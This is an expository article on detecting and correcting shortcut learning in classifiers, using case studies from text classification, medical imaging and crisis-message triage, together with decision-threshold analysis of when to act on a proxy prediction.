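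The researchers first showed GPT-4o batches of training examples without labels and asked for patterns that the task doesn't require. GPT-4o had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences, for example by checking whether the second is more than 1.5 times as long as the first. It proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the program removed duplicates and faulty code. The choice of language model seems to matter little, because an open-weight model proposed nine of the ten patterns that were eventually selected in the GPT-4o run.

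The program then counted how often each rule and each label occurred together. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, or *p*-value, of an association at least as strong as the one observed if the rule and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so up to about 26 would pass at the usual 5% level by chance alone. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

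*p*ₖ ≤ (*k* / *m*) × 0.05

and accepts it and all smaller ones. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted associations should be false. Each association also had to hold in separate data, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The program kept the ten rules with the best combination of odds ratio, precision and coverage, which is the share of a label's examples that a rule matches.

The next check used examples where the cue and the label disagree. A model that relies on negation words should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often when a pair contains one. All ten rules passed this check for both models, but the result could have another cause, such as pairs with negation being harder in general.

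To rule this out, GPT-4o rewrote examples so that a rule no longer matched but the correct label stayed the same. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labelled each new version without being told the intended answer, and the program rejected versions where its answer differed. The effect of an edit is

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text)

so if the model's probability of "contradiction" falls from 80% to 70%, Δ*p* is −10 points. The researchers counted a rule as used if the average fell by more than 3 points and the fall was statistically significant. The table shows four of the ten rules. The average changes appear to be BERT's.

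| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Average Δ*p* | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| Second sentence has a negation word | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| The sentences have opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, and "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

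The paper's introduction gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for the word "never", but its appendix shows that this figure is for a rule covering 21 negation words, including "no", "not" and "don't". It gives no separate figure for "never".

Nine of the ten rules passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, but the rule with the highest odds ratio failed for both. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The principle is right, but this rule is weak evidence for it. Its average change was well past the 3-point threshold and almost as large as the confirmed effect for negation words. It failed because only 27 different examples were available, too few to distinguish a real effect of that size from chance. RoBERTa's results on three other rules are better evidence, since it barely responded to edits for them while BERT clearly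 used them.

On film reviews, UNMASK confirmed no rules. The rules listed words such as "excellent" and "terrible" and had average odds ratios of about 5. The researchers had enough examples to test five rules on one collection and eight on another. They argue that these words express the sentiment the model is meant to detect, so they are not shortcuts. However, each edited review had to remain just as positive or negative, so other words still carried the sentiment. If a model relied equally on "terrible" and a dozen similar words, it would also show almost no change when an edit replaced one with another. BERT may therefore still use the listed words, even though the result shows it doesn't need them.

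UNMASK can find only patterns that someone can write as a rule about the text, which excludes patterns such as topic or writing style. It also often removes several patterns in one edit, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each.

### Can an edit leave the meaning unchanged?

An edit that changes the meaning as well as the cue makes a sound model look dependent on that cue. A human reviewer checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits and judged that 94 kept the correct label. Five of the six failures were among the 50 sentence pairs, and in those five the rewrite had weakened the original, for example by turning "never" into "rarely".

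A 10% failure rate could matter. If the failed edits had each reduced a sound model's probability by 100 points, the average change would be −10, which is larger than the measured effect of negation words. The actual distortion is probably much smaller, because the reviewer considered all five edits borderline. The researchers also tested RoBERTa on the same edits, which provides another check. If the edits for the three rules that only BERT used had changed the meaning, RoBERTa's probabilities should have fallen too.

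Edits can also remove too little. In one published example, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The rule no longer matched because "cannot" is not one of its 21 words, but the sentence was still negative. A model that responds to negation in general may barely react to such an edit, and so look less dependent on the cue than it is.

Editing a feature that is part of the concept is even harder. UNMASK's largest effect on online comments came from removing insults such as "idiot", which lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. The edited comments were supposed to remain toxic, but a comment can become much milder and still be toxic. When that happens, some of the drop is what a good classifier should produce.

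Replacing a painkiller's name with "something" in a crisis message also removes information about whether the person has the means to act, so the estimated risk should change. A better test is to swap the medicine's brand name for its generic name. This keeps the meaning the same, so a large change in the prediction would show that the classifier relies on the particular word. As a control, developers can make edits of similar length that leave the name in place, to measure how much rewording alone changes the prediction.

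### Shortcut testing: changing what the model encodes

Removing a patient's age from an X-ray is harder than removing a word from a sentence. Age also affects the risk of many diseases, so a model's use of it may be justified. Brown and colleagues therefore varied how strongly a model encoded age and checked how this affected the fairness of its errors.

They added a second output to the network that predicted age from the same internal layers as the diagnosis. During training, they either strengthened the signal from this output, so that the network encoded age more accurately, or reversed it, so that the network discarded information about age. They trained 125 networks, using 25 signal strengths with five random seeds each. For each network, they calculated how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms varied with patients' ages. If the networks that encoded less age information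 were consistently fairer, they concluded that training had produced a shortcut.

The table gives the rank correlation between a network's error in predicting age and the unfairness of its diagnoses. A negative value means that networks with less information about age were fairer.

| Condition and training data | Difference in average age | Correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
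| The same, with a larger age gap | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| The same, with ages balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, in photographs of skin | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

Adding an artificial age gap strengthened the relationship and balancing the data removed it, which is good evidence that the method works. The experiment also shows why a network's ability to encode age does not prove that it uses age to classify. Among networks that could predict age to within about 9 years on average, error rates differed by only 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, but by 47% per decade after training on biased data.

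The acne result is less clear. The model encoded age and was worse at detecting acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no significant evidence of a shortcut and suggest other causes, such as acne looking different at different ages. However, the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. Only the X-ray correlation was statistically significant, but that is not enough to show that the models behave differently.

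In another test, networks that encoded patients' race more strongly were less fair in detecting an enlarged heart. Some of the alternative networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the shortcut was not necessary for good performance.

Shortcut testing requires records of the attribute and only covers attributes that someone has chosen to test. Because it retrains the model many times, it shows a tendency of the training process rather than the behaviour of one finished network. It does not measure the size of the shortcut's effect.

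### Subgroups, other sites and later dates

Developers can find out whether relying on a feature causes errors by comparing cases where the cue and the label agree with cases where they disagree. Overall accuracy can hide the difference. Ravuru and Srivastava formed 16 groups of online comments from eight identities and two labels. BERT classified 92.6% of the comments correctly overall, but only 59.0% in the worst group, toxic comments that mentioned Christians. Its errors in that group were missed abuse, whereas the better-known problem with identity terms is flagging harmless comments as toxic.

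Some test sets consist mainly of cases where a known shortcut should give the wrong answer. BERT classified 84.6% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly. When the second sentence reused words from the first but didn't follow from it, BERT was right only 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. These test sets are very sensitive to the shortcut they target, but a good result doesn't show whether a model relies on other shortcuts.

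Subgroup tests require a record of which group each case belongs to, and small groups give uncertain results, as with the suicide-risk models. Comparing groups also misses a cue that misleads the classifier equally in all of them.

Testing a classifier at another hospital or helpline can reveal features tied to one site's equipment or procedures, but it will miss a shortcut that both sites share, such as a chest drain. A poor result can also have causes other than a shortcut. The networks that Sourget and colleagues trained on X-rays with the lungs removed did poorly on complete X-rays from another collection. But a network trained only on the outlined lungs did even worse, with an AUC of 0.53 for detecting fluid, although its training images showed nothing outside the lungs. The second collection may differ in its patients or labels, and the change from masked to complete images may also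 have worsened the results.

Developers can use later dates in the same way, by training on records up to a certain month and testing on later ones. This imitates actual use, and it can catch features that depend on a form, a schedule or a referral arrangement that has since changed. It will not catch a shortcut that has stayed reliable so far, or one that fails only after people start acting on the classifier's predictions, as with asthma and pneumonia.

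### Implausible targets and missing evidence

A negative control is a test that a sound method should fail. Developers can train a model to predict something the input should not reveal, as in the study of knee X-rays and beer. They can also remove the part of the input that holds the real evidence, as Sourget's team did with the lungs. If the model succeeds anyway, the data contain usable cues, but the original classifier does not necessarily use them. Failure is evidence against only those cues that would have helped predict that particular target.

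Negative controls can test the detection method as well as the classifier. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* tests its method on the paired-sound classifiers described earlier. The dog-and-clock classifier serves as the control because it had not learned a shortcut. The method silences short segments of a recording to find which ones affect the output, then keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe the remaining audio, and another language model looks for descriptions that recur.

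The method reported "laughter" for applause, and speech for cars and liquids. It reported only a "continuous sound" for birds recorded with wind, so a person would have to listen to the recordings to identify the cue. It correctly reported no clocks for the dog classifier. But it also described applause as an "explosion" for a classifier trained without the planted sounds, so its descriptions are suggestions to check.

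### Auditing a crisis-message classifier

Suppose a helpline uses a neural network to predict from a person's opening message whether a counsellor will rate them high-risk. All the figures in this audit are invented.

As a negative control, the auditors first train a copy of the network to predict whether the last digit of the person's phone number is even. Its AUC should be 0.5 but is 0.58. They discover that some people wrote several times and have messages in both the training and test data, so the network can recognise them. After the auditors put all of each person's messages on the same side of the split and retrain both networks, the phone-number network's AUC falls to 0.5.

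The new test set has 20,000 messages, 1,000 of them rated high-risk. The network flags 1,760 messages, 700 of them correctly, so its recall is 70% and its precision is 40%. The auditors rank words by lift and select three for further tests. For each word, they compare false alarm rates for messages with and without it, and then remove it from messages while trying to keep their meaning.

| | "campus" | "tonight" | "sorry" |
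|---|---|---|---|
| Messages containing the word | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Rated high-risk | 200 | 250 | 200 |
| Lift | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| False alarm rate with the word | 60% | 20% | 5.6% |
| False alarm rate without it | 5% | 5% | 5.6% |
| Average change after the edit | −27 points | −2 points | −1 point |

"Sorry" is associated with the label, but the network hardly seems to use it. "Tonight" has a high false alarm rate. Replacing it with "this evening" barely changes the probability, but replacing it with "next year" lowers the probability by 20 points. So the network responds to the timing, which is part of the concept, rather than to the word.

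A supervisor recognises "campus" as part of "campus referral", the phrase that a university's counselling service asks students it is worried about to put at the start of their messages. The phrase predicts high risk because the service has already noticed the danger. SHAP divides the credit about equally between the two words. When the auditors delete "campus" alone, the probability falls by only 6 points, but when they delete the whole phrase, it falls by 27.

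Without the phrase, the network flags 124 of the 200 high-risk students instead of 180. That is a recall of 62%, close to the 65% for everyone else, and the false alarm rate for students falls from 60% to 6%. A probe can still identify the university's students from the network's activations with an AUC of 0.80, probably because they write about exams and halls of residence. However, there is little sign that this information affects the network's predictions once the phrase is gone.

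The auditors also check the label, because counsellors could see the phrase when they rated the risk. Two experienced counsellors reread 60 of the students' high-risk conversations with the phrase hidden. They agree with 54 of the ratings, so most of the ratings seem to reflect the conversations themselves.

Then the university prints the phrase on posters for all its students. Over the next three months, 300 messages contain it, but only 15 are high-risk. The network flags 177 of the 300, and only 12 of those are high-risk. Its overall precision falls from 40% to 26%, while its precision on messages without the phrase stays at 36%. The earlier edits had shown that the network relied on the phrase before the posters went up, and the later messages show how much this reliance can lower precision.

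These tests cover only the words that the auditors chose. To look for other features, the auditors read 100 of the 300 high-risk messages that the network missed in the original test. Of these, 35% were under five words long, compared with 10% of the high-risk messages it caught, so message length is the next feature to test.

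## When acting on a proxy helps and when it misleads

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, distinguish predicting an outcome from knowing what an action will change. In their examples, a person who sees dark clouds can decide to take an umbrella without knowing what causes rain, but a policymaker who hopes to end a drought with a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. A proxy feature can be very good for predicting an outcome but useless for judging whether an action will change it.

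Suppose the payoff π depends on an action *x* and an outcome *y*. The effect of doing slightly more of *x* is

dπ/d*x* = ∂π/∂*x* + (∂π/∂*y*) × (∂*y*/∂*x*)

The first term is what the action is worth if the outcome stays the same. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, so estimating this term requires predicting *y*. The second term is what the action is worth because it changes the outcome, and estimating it requires understanding cause and effect. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which has no effect on the weather. The first term is zero for a rain dance, which has no value unless it brings rain.

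In an umbrella problem, only the accuracy of the prediction matters, so the features behind it don't have to be causes. A crisis line uses painkiller names this way when it moves messages containing them up its queue. But persuading people not to type those names would protect nobody, and a counsellor can't tell from the names alone whether a safety plan would be enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply the idea to hip and knee replacements. Recovery takes months, so they count the operation as futile if the patient dies within a year. They used insurance claims from before surgery to predict deaths among 98,090 older Americans who had a joint replaced in 2010. In the test data, 24.2% of the riskiest tenth died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 4.2% of all patients. The researchers estimated that giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients at average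 risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, or nearly four for each futile operation avoided.

Prediction is enough here only because doctors already know that the surgery relieves pain for as long as the patient lives. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself may have caused some of them.

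"Prediction Policy Problems", a study of hip and knee replacement, checked whether the patients most likely to die were also in the most pain and so had the most to gain from surgery. Visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk of death. Similarly, a risk score orders a queue well only if the people at higher risk also gain more from going first. Suppose a helpline can phone 100 people tonight and must choose between two groups of that size. In the first group, 30% will go to hospital without a call and 28% with one. In the second, the figures are 20% and 10%. Ranking by risk would put the first group at the top and prevent two admissions, while phoning the second group would prevent ten.

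Acting on a proxy is safe only under four conditions. The label must match what the decision needs. The link between feature and label must still hold after the decision is made, and it must hold across the groups and sites where people use the model. Finally, people must not change their behaviour in response to the model.

### A label that matches the decision

The health-cost algorithm failed this condition because it found expensive patients when hospitals wanted to find sick ones. A system at Cerebral, an American online mental health care company, comes much closer to meeting it. Cerebral's patients send messages about appointments, medication and sometimes a crisis. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis chat messages*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) describe a classifier that sends possible crisis messages to a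 specialist.

A message was labeled positive if it deserved a specialist's attention because it suggested suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence or self-injury. Unclear messages such as "I need help" counted too. The system only shows messages to specialists, so the label is almost the same as the decision it informs. It would be a poor label for deciding where to send the police, because "I'm so depressed" counts as a correct alarm.

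The system first discards messages that contain none of the 275 words and phrases on its list. A logistic regression then scores the rest using phrases of up to five words. In October 2022 the system processed 102,471 patient messages, about 0.5% of which were crises. Its recall was 97.5%, precision 66% and AUC 0.975. These figures imply roughly 27 alerts a day, about nine of them false. Some of the missed messages used phrases not on the list, such as "tired of being alive".

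The true recall may be lower. Specialists recorded a missed crisis only if it reached them by another route, so a crisis message that everyone overlooked counted as correctly ignored. On an earlier test set, the AUC was 0.82 and the precision was 35%, barely above the base rate of 33%. That set included many messages from the week before a recorded crisis, which were probably harder to classify. The researchers report that randomly removing non-crisis messages from the October data, to match the earlier base rate, also lowered the AUC to 0.82, which is puzzling because AUC does not depend on the base rate.

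The daily median time between a patient sending a message and a specialist reviewing it was 8 to 13 minutes. Before the system, responses took more than nine hours on average, according to an internal analysis. The comparison exaggerates the improvement if a few very long waits raised the earlier average, because such waits have little effect on a median. The new figure also covers only messages that the system flagged. There was no control group, so other changes at the company could have contributed to the improvement.

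Even so, these weaknesses probably don't explain a difference between hours and minutes. Specialists usually reviewed an alert within a minute, and most of the remaining wait occurred because the program checked for new messages only every ten minutes. Swaminathan and colleagues also cite a comparison from Crisis Text Line that uses the same statistics before and after. Its model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3, and the 75th-percentile wait from 35 minutes to 11. Neither result shows what happened to the patients afterwards.

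### A link that survives the decision

A prediction can stop being true once someone acts on it. A model's prediction that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk would have become false if hospitals had sent those patients home. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* treats deploying a prediction system as a change of policy, because the system alters how decision-makers behave.

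Bail decisions raise a similar difficulty. A judge has to predict whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, but the records show this only for defendants whom judges released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues report in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that an algorithm could reduce crime by improving on judges' predictions. They add that achieving this requires unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions.

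REACH VET, a suicide prevention programme for American veterans, changes the records that its model uses. Each month, the model ranks Veterans Health Administration patients by predicted suicide risk, using data that include diagnoses, medications, past attempts and use of health care. At each of 141 facilities, staff receive the names of patients who have entered the top 0.1%. Clinicians review those patients' treatment and contact them to offer more help, such as a safety plan. This can add appointments and reduce emergency visits, which changes the patients' records of health-care use. If the outreach prevents suicides, a model retrained on the new records could also underestimate these patients' risk without it.

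A plain before-and-after comparison would also be misleading because patients often enter the top tier during an unusually bad period, and many would improve without help. To account for this, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, measured the change from the six months before patients entered the top tier to the six months after. They subtracted the change among patients just below the cut-off, then subtracted the same difference calculated for a period before the programme began. The table gives the change in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt, in percentage points.

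| Period | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme, 2017–2018 | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Before the programme, 2014–2015 | −7 | −3 | −4 |

The share fell by two percentage points more with the programme than without it, or by five points more after adjustment for age and sex. McCarthy and colleagues call the adjusted figure a 5% reduction, but it is a difference in percentage points. The groups differed little in age and sex, so it is surprising that adjusting for them more than doubled the estimate. Two points is the more cautious figure. With the programme, patients also completed slightly more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to receive a new safety plan.

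The evaluation found no effect on deaths. With the programme, 84 of 30,288 patients in the top tier (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) before it. The programme may still save lives, because the evaluation was too small to reliably detect a 10% fall in suicides. The researchers calculated that they would need at least 430,598 observations to do so, and they had 146,223.

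Recorded attempts are an imperfect outcome measure for the same reasons they are imperfect labels. Closer attention may lead clinicians to record attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide part of the benefit. The evaluation also tests the algorithm and the outreach together. The algorithm selected the patients in both periods, so the results cannot show whether it chooses patients better than clinicians would if they could offer the same extra help.

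### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

An established measure can also be less accurate for some groups. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale developed decades ago from work with white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress or other causes outside the knee could explain the difference, or their knees could have damage that the grade doesn't reflect.

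In a 2021 study, researchers trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients reported. They used 25,049 images for training and development and tested the network on 11,320 images from other patients. On a standard pain scale, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from a radiologist and 6.1 points among those with the same prediction from the network. The network's predictions accounted for 43% of the gap and the grade for 9%, which suggests that more of the pain comes from the knee than the grade indicates.

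The network reduced the gap more when its training data was diverse. When trained without any Black patients, it reduced the gap by 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. With diverse training sets of the same size, it reduced the gap by an average of 4.9 times as much.

The network apparently picked up information in the images that the grade omits. But the X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Dartmouth Health's networks used X-rays from the same collection to predict who avoided beer and refried beans, based on cues such as differences in X-ray equipment. The knee-pain network could have relied on similar cues.

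Several things make this less likely. The network's predictions were better than the standard grade within racial, income and education groups, so it had not merely learned to recognise which group a patient belonged to. The researchers found no evidence that it relied on marks in the image or on features specific to one recruitment site. Knee damage can also cause pain, whereas no known mechanism links eating beans to how a knee looks.

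The researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network used. Its predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Using its predictions to judge severity would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. But predicting these patients' pain doesn't show whether surgery would relieve it. A trial could test this by giving surgery to some of the patients whom only the network identifies.

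### When people learn what the model looks for

A proxy can become misleading because people, unlike the weather, can react to how it is used. Kleinberg and colleagues list targeting health inspections as a prediction problem and cite work that uses online reviews to predict hygiene results. If restaurant owners knew that reviews determined who was inspected, they could post flattering ones instead of cleaning the kitchen. The model would then miss dirty restaurants that it used to find. Economists call this problem manipulability, and *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* covers it alongside fairness.

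People who know which words a crisis line's classifier relies on might change what they write. Some might add an alarming word to get a faster answer, which would cause more false alarms and longer waits for people who didn't know about the word. Others might leave out a plan or a painkiller's name for fear that the service will call the police. That is more dangerous, because their messages then resemble those of people at low risk. Either could happen at Crisis Text Line, which has publicised which words predict a rescue. Researchers cannot use old conversations to estimate how many people would do either, because those conversations date from before people knew about the words.

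A service can reduce the incentive to hide information by using the words only to answer people sooner. It could also compare messages over time. If a word becomes more common while the number of emergencies stays the same, people may be using it to move up the queue. Concealment is harder to detect because the service would need to learn about later emergencies among people whose messages gave no sign of danger.

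### Clinicians shown the reasons for a wrong answer

When one of these conditions fails, the person reading the prediction may still notice the mistake. Developers can make this more likely by displaying an explanation next to each prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 US clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be a cause. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

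Without any predictions, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

| Prediction | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by far more than the standard predictions improved it. Explanations recovered 2.3 percentage points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have done nothing or recovered more than half of it. Even at the upper end of that interval, clinicians would be less accurate than they were without the model.

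One of the biased models treated an age of 80 or over as a sign of pneumonia. The model's explanations highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Although these explanations exposed the fault, clinicians still followed the predictions. Many may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Training might help, but the experiment did not test it. Clinicians may take more care with real patients than with written cases.

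The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding maps of the image areas that mattered most raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. The review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave high trust ratings to explanations from Grad-CAM, the gradient method mentioned earlier, but more trust is useful only if the prediction is right.

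Pressure to agree with a model may increase the harm from a misleading proxy. *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?*, a 2026 written debate in Psychiatric Times, cites a study of mental health decisions in primary care. When a model's suggestion conflicted with a doctor's first judgement, the doctor switched to the suggestion in nearly two-thirds of cases, sometimes inappropriately.

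Explanations are still useful before a classifier reaches the clinic, because a developer who examines hundreds of them can notice the same irrelevant word or mark recurring, as with the newsgroup headers that LIME revealed. A clinician sees one patient at a time and has to decide quickly, so it is safer to look for proxy features during testing than to expect clinicians to catch them.

### One score, two thresholds

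How accurate a prediction has to be depends on what someone will do with it. Let *p* be the probability that a person is in imminent danger, *B* the benefit of acting if they are, and *C* the harm of acting if they are not. Acting does more good than harm on average when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > 1 / (1 + *B*/*C*)

Swaminathan and colleagues used this reasoning at Cerebral. They asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. The group settled on 20, which gives a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%. In practice the system used a threshold of 1%, which would mean accepting 99 false alarms to avoid missing one crisis if its probabilities were accurate. The survey did not include patients, who have the most to lose from a missed crisis.

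Suppose 10,000 people write to a helpline, 100 of them in imminent danger, and a classifier's probabilities are accurate.

| Predicted probability | People | In danger |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 4% | 500 | 20 |
| about 0.2% | 9,250 | 20 |

Answering someone sooner makes others wait a little longer. If reaching a person in danger early is worth 50 such delays, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The helpline would move 750 people to the front of the queue and reach 80 of the 100 in danger. Precision would be only 11%, but the other 670 people would only get a quick answer they did not urgently need.

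Sending the police to those 750 people would mean 670 needless visits. A visit can frighten or humiliate someone, and it can end in an involuntary hospital stay. If a needless visit does as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold rises to 50%. The helpline would then send police to only 50 people, 20 of them needlessly, and police would not visit 70 of the 100 people in danger.

The benefit *B* depends on how much the visit helps. If it helps only half as much as the service assumed, the threshold rises to 67% and no group in the table qualifies, even though the classifier is unchanged. Deciding whether to send police therefore requires causal evidence about police visits, which better predictions of danger can't provide.

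In Psychiatric Times, opponents of mandatory AI risk scores point out that if a model has 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and 1% of patients are at risk, only 8.3% of the patients it flags are actually at risk. Such a flag would be a good reason to ask a patient more questions, but a very weak one for holding them against their will. In REACH VET's top tier, about one patient in 360 died by suicide within six months. A phone call is reasonable at that level of risk, but compulsory treatment based on the score alone would not be.

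A service can use the classifier on the opening message to decide whom to answer first, then decide how to respond after a counsellor has found out whether the person has a plan, has already taken an overdose or will accept help. The counsellor can also misjudge the situation, but will have far more information than the words that moved the message up the queue.

### The dispute over active rescue

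Supporters of active rescue argue that death is irreversible and that a suicidal crisis can pass. Someone who has taken an overdose may lose consciousness before they can accept help. Supporters see contacting a crisis line as a sign that part of the person wants to live, and believe that a counsellor who knows of the danger and does nothing has abandoned them. Swaminathan and colleagues similarly argue that immediate intervention can divert a person from an attempt. Supporters can also point out that services such as Crisis Text Line normally try to agree on a safety plan before attempting a rescue.

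Opponents of unwanted intervention argue that force can cause lasting harm to someone who asked only to talk. The critics in Psychiatric Times write about emergency departments, but several of their objections also apply to crisis lines. They warn that false alarms can lead to involuntary hospitalisation, stigma and trauma, and can destroy the trust that psychiatric care depends on. They want randomised trials to show fewer suicide attempts or deaths before hospitals have to use such scores. The advocates in the same debate reply that clinicians working without the scores also make many mistakes, and that refusing tools that could reduce suicides would be unethical.

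That reply is stronger for a tool that prompts a conversation than for one that leads to force. A crisis line also has less information than an emergency department, because the person may be anonymous and nobody can examine them. If police are sent, they may arrive at the person's door without knowing what the person said.

The effect on trust could decide whether a service should be able to call the police without consent, even for someone who cares only about preventing suicide attempts. Suppose 100 people in danger contact a service. If it promises never to call the police without consent, 80 of them tell the counsellor about the danger, and talking prevents an attempt by 40% of those 80, or 32 people. If the service may call the police, it prevents an attempt by 50% of those who disclose the danger, so it prevents more attempts overall only if more than 64 people still disclose it. If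 only 60 do, it prevents 30 attempts, two fewer than with the promise, even though rescue helps the people it reaches.

These figures are invented, and a service's own records cannot supply the real ones. The records show how many people the service rescued, but not how many of them would have survived anyway or how many people said less because they feared a rescue. To estimate how many would have survived, researchers would have to follow up similar people whom services did and did not rescue. To estimate how many said less, they could compare what people disclose to services with different policies on consent, if they adjust for differences in who contacts each service.

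## Changing the label, removing the feature or keeping it

When a label doesn't match the concept, changing how a classifier uses its features won't help. The model in the invented hospital already predicted every patient's cost exactly, so rebalancing the patients or training harder on group B would have produced the same model and the same unfair ranking. The hospital needed a label that measured illness. In the real cost audit, Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score, and a new label removed most of that difference.

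By contrast, relabelling would not help with the newspaper's logo, because the classifier relied on it even though every photograph of a house had the correct label. Developers have to change the data, the training or the finished model instead.

### Balanced data and edited copies

The logo agreed with the label in 90% of the photographs. Out of 1,000 photographs, 450 show a fire and the logo, 450 show neither, 50 show a fire without the logo and 50 show the logo without a fire. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to balance classes, which also work for groups like these. Subsetting discards photographs until each group has 50, leaving only 200. Upsampling keeps them all but draws each photograph in the small groups nine times as often. Upweighting multiplies the loss on photographs in the small groups by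 nine.

After any of these changes, the logo agrees with the label half the time and the best model ignores it.

| Best model for | Accuracy where the logo agrees | Accuracy where it disagrees | Accuracy on the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original data | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| The balanced data | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst, rises from 0% to 80%, while overall accuracy falls by ten points. Balancing only the labels would change nothing here, because half the houses are on fire and the labels are therefore already balanced.

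Counterfactual examples break the same link by adding data. The developer copies each photograph, adds the logo if it was absent or erases it if it was present, and keeps the label. Every house then appears once with the logo and once without it. Editing text this way carries the same risk as editing it for testing. If a rewrite turns a threat into a harmless remark, the copy keeps a label that is now wrong.

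### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the aim of training. Developers sort the examples into groups by label and cue. They then repeatedly measure each group's average loss, give more weight to the group with the highest loss and adjust the model. Formally, they look for

min over *f* of max over *g* of E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) | group *g*]

In the fire example, ordinary training produces a loss of 0.10 where the logo agrees with the label and 1.67 where it disagrees. The average loss is 0.25 because disagreements are rare. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group instead, and its best solution puts no weight on the logo and has a loss of 0.50 in every group. The method requires a group label for every training example, and it can magnify labelling mistakes in small groups.

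Last-layer retraining takes less work. The developer trains a network in the usual way, freezes all the layers before the last, and trains a new last layer on held-out examples. The original version, deep feature reweighting, uses the same number of held-out examples from each group, so only those examples need group labels. The method assumes that the network has already learned the core features and that its last layer merely gives the shortcut too much weight. If the earlier layers never learned to detect flames, a new last layer cannot use flames as evidence.

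Hill and colleagues found that retraining brought a large improvement when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but none when the balance was the same. Earlier researchers had found that retraining helped even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that ordinary training squeezes each class's internal representations together around those of the largest group, but their experiments didn't support this.

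Some versions improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γ*p*), adjusted for class size, where *p* is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with *p* = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with *p* = 0.9. The shortcut will fail on many of the examples the network got wrong, but some will just be difficult or mislabelled.

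### What UNMASK's groups achieved

UNMASK, the program that confirms which surface patterns a text classifier uses, can also supply the groups. A confirmed rule, such as "the second sentence contains a negation word", sorts the training examples into these groups automatically. Ravuru and Srivastava tried several debiasing methods with them. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words.

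| Test | Model | Ordinary training | Best debiasing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, accuracy | BERT | 52.4% | 65.0% |
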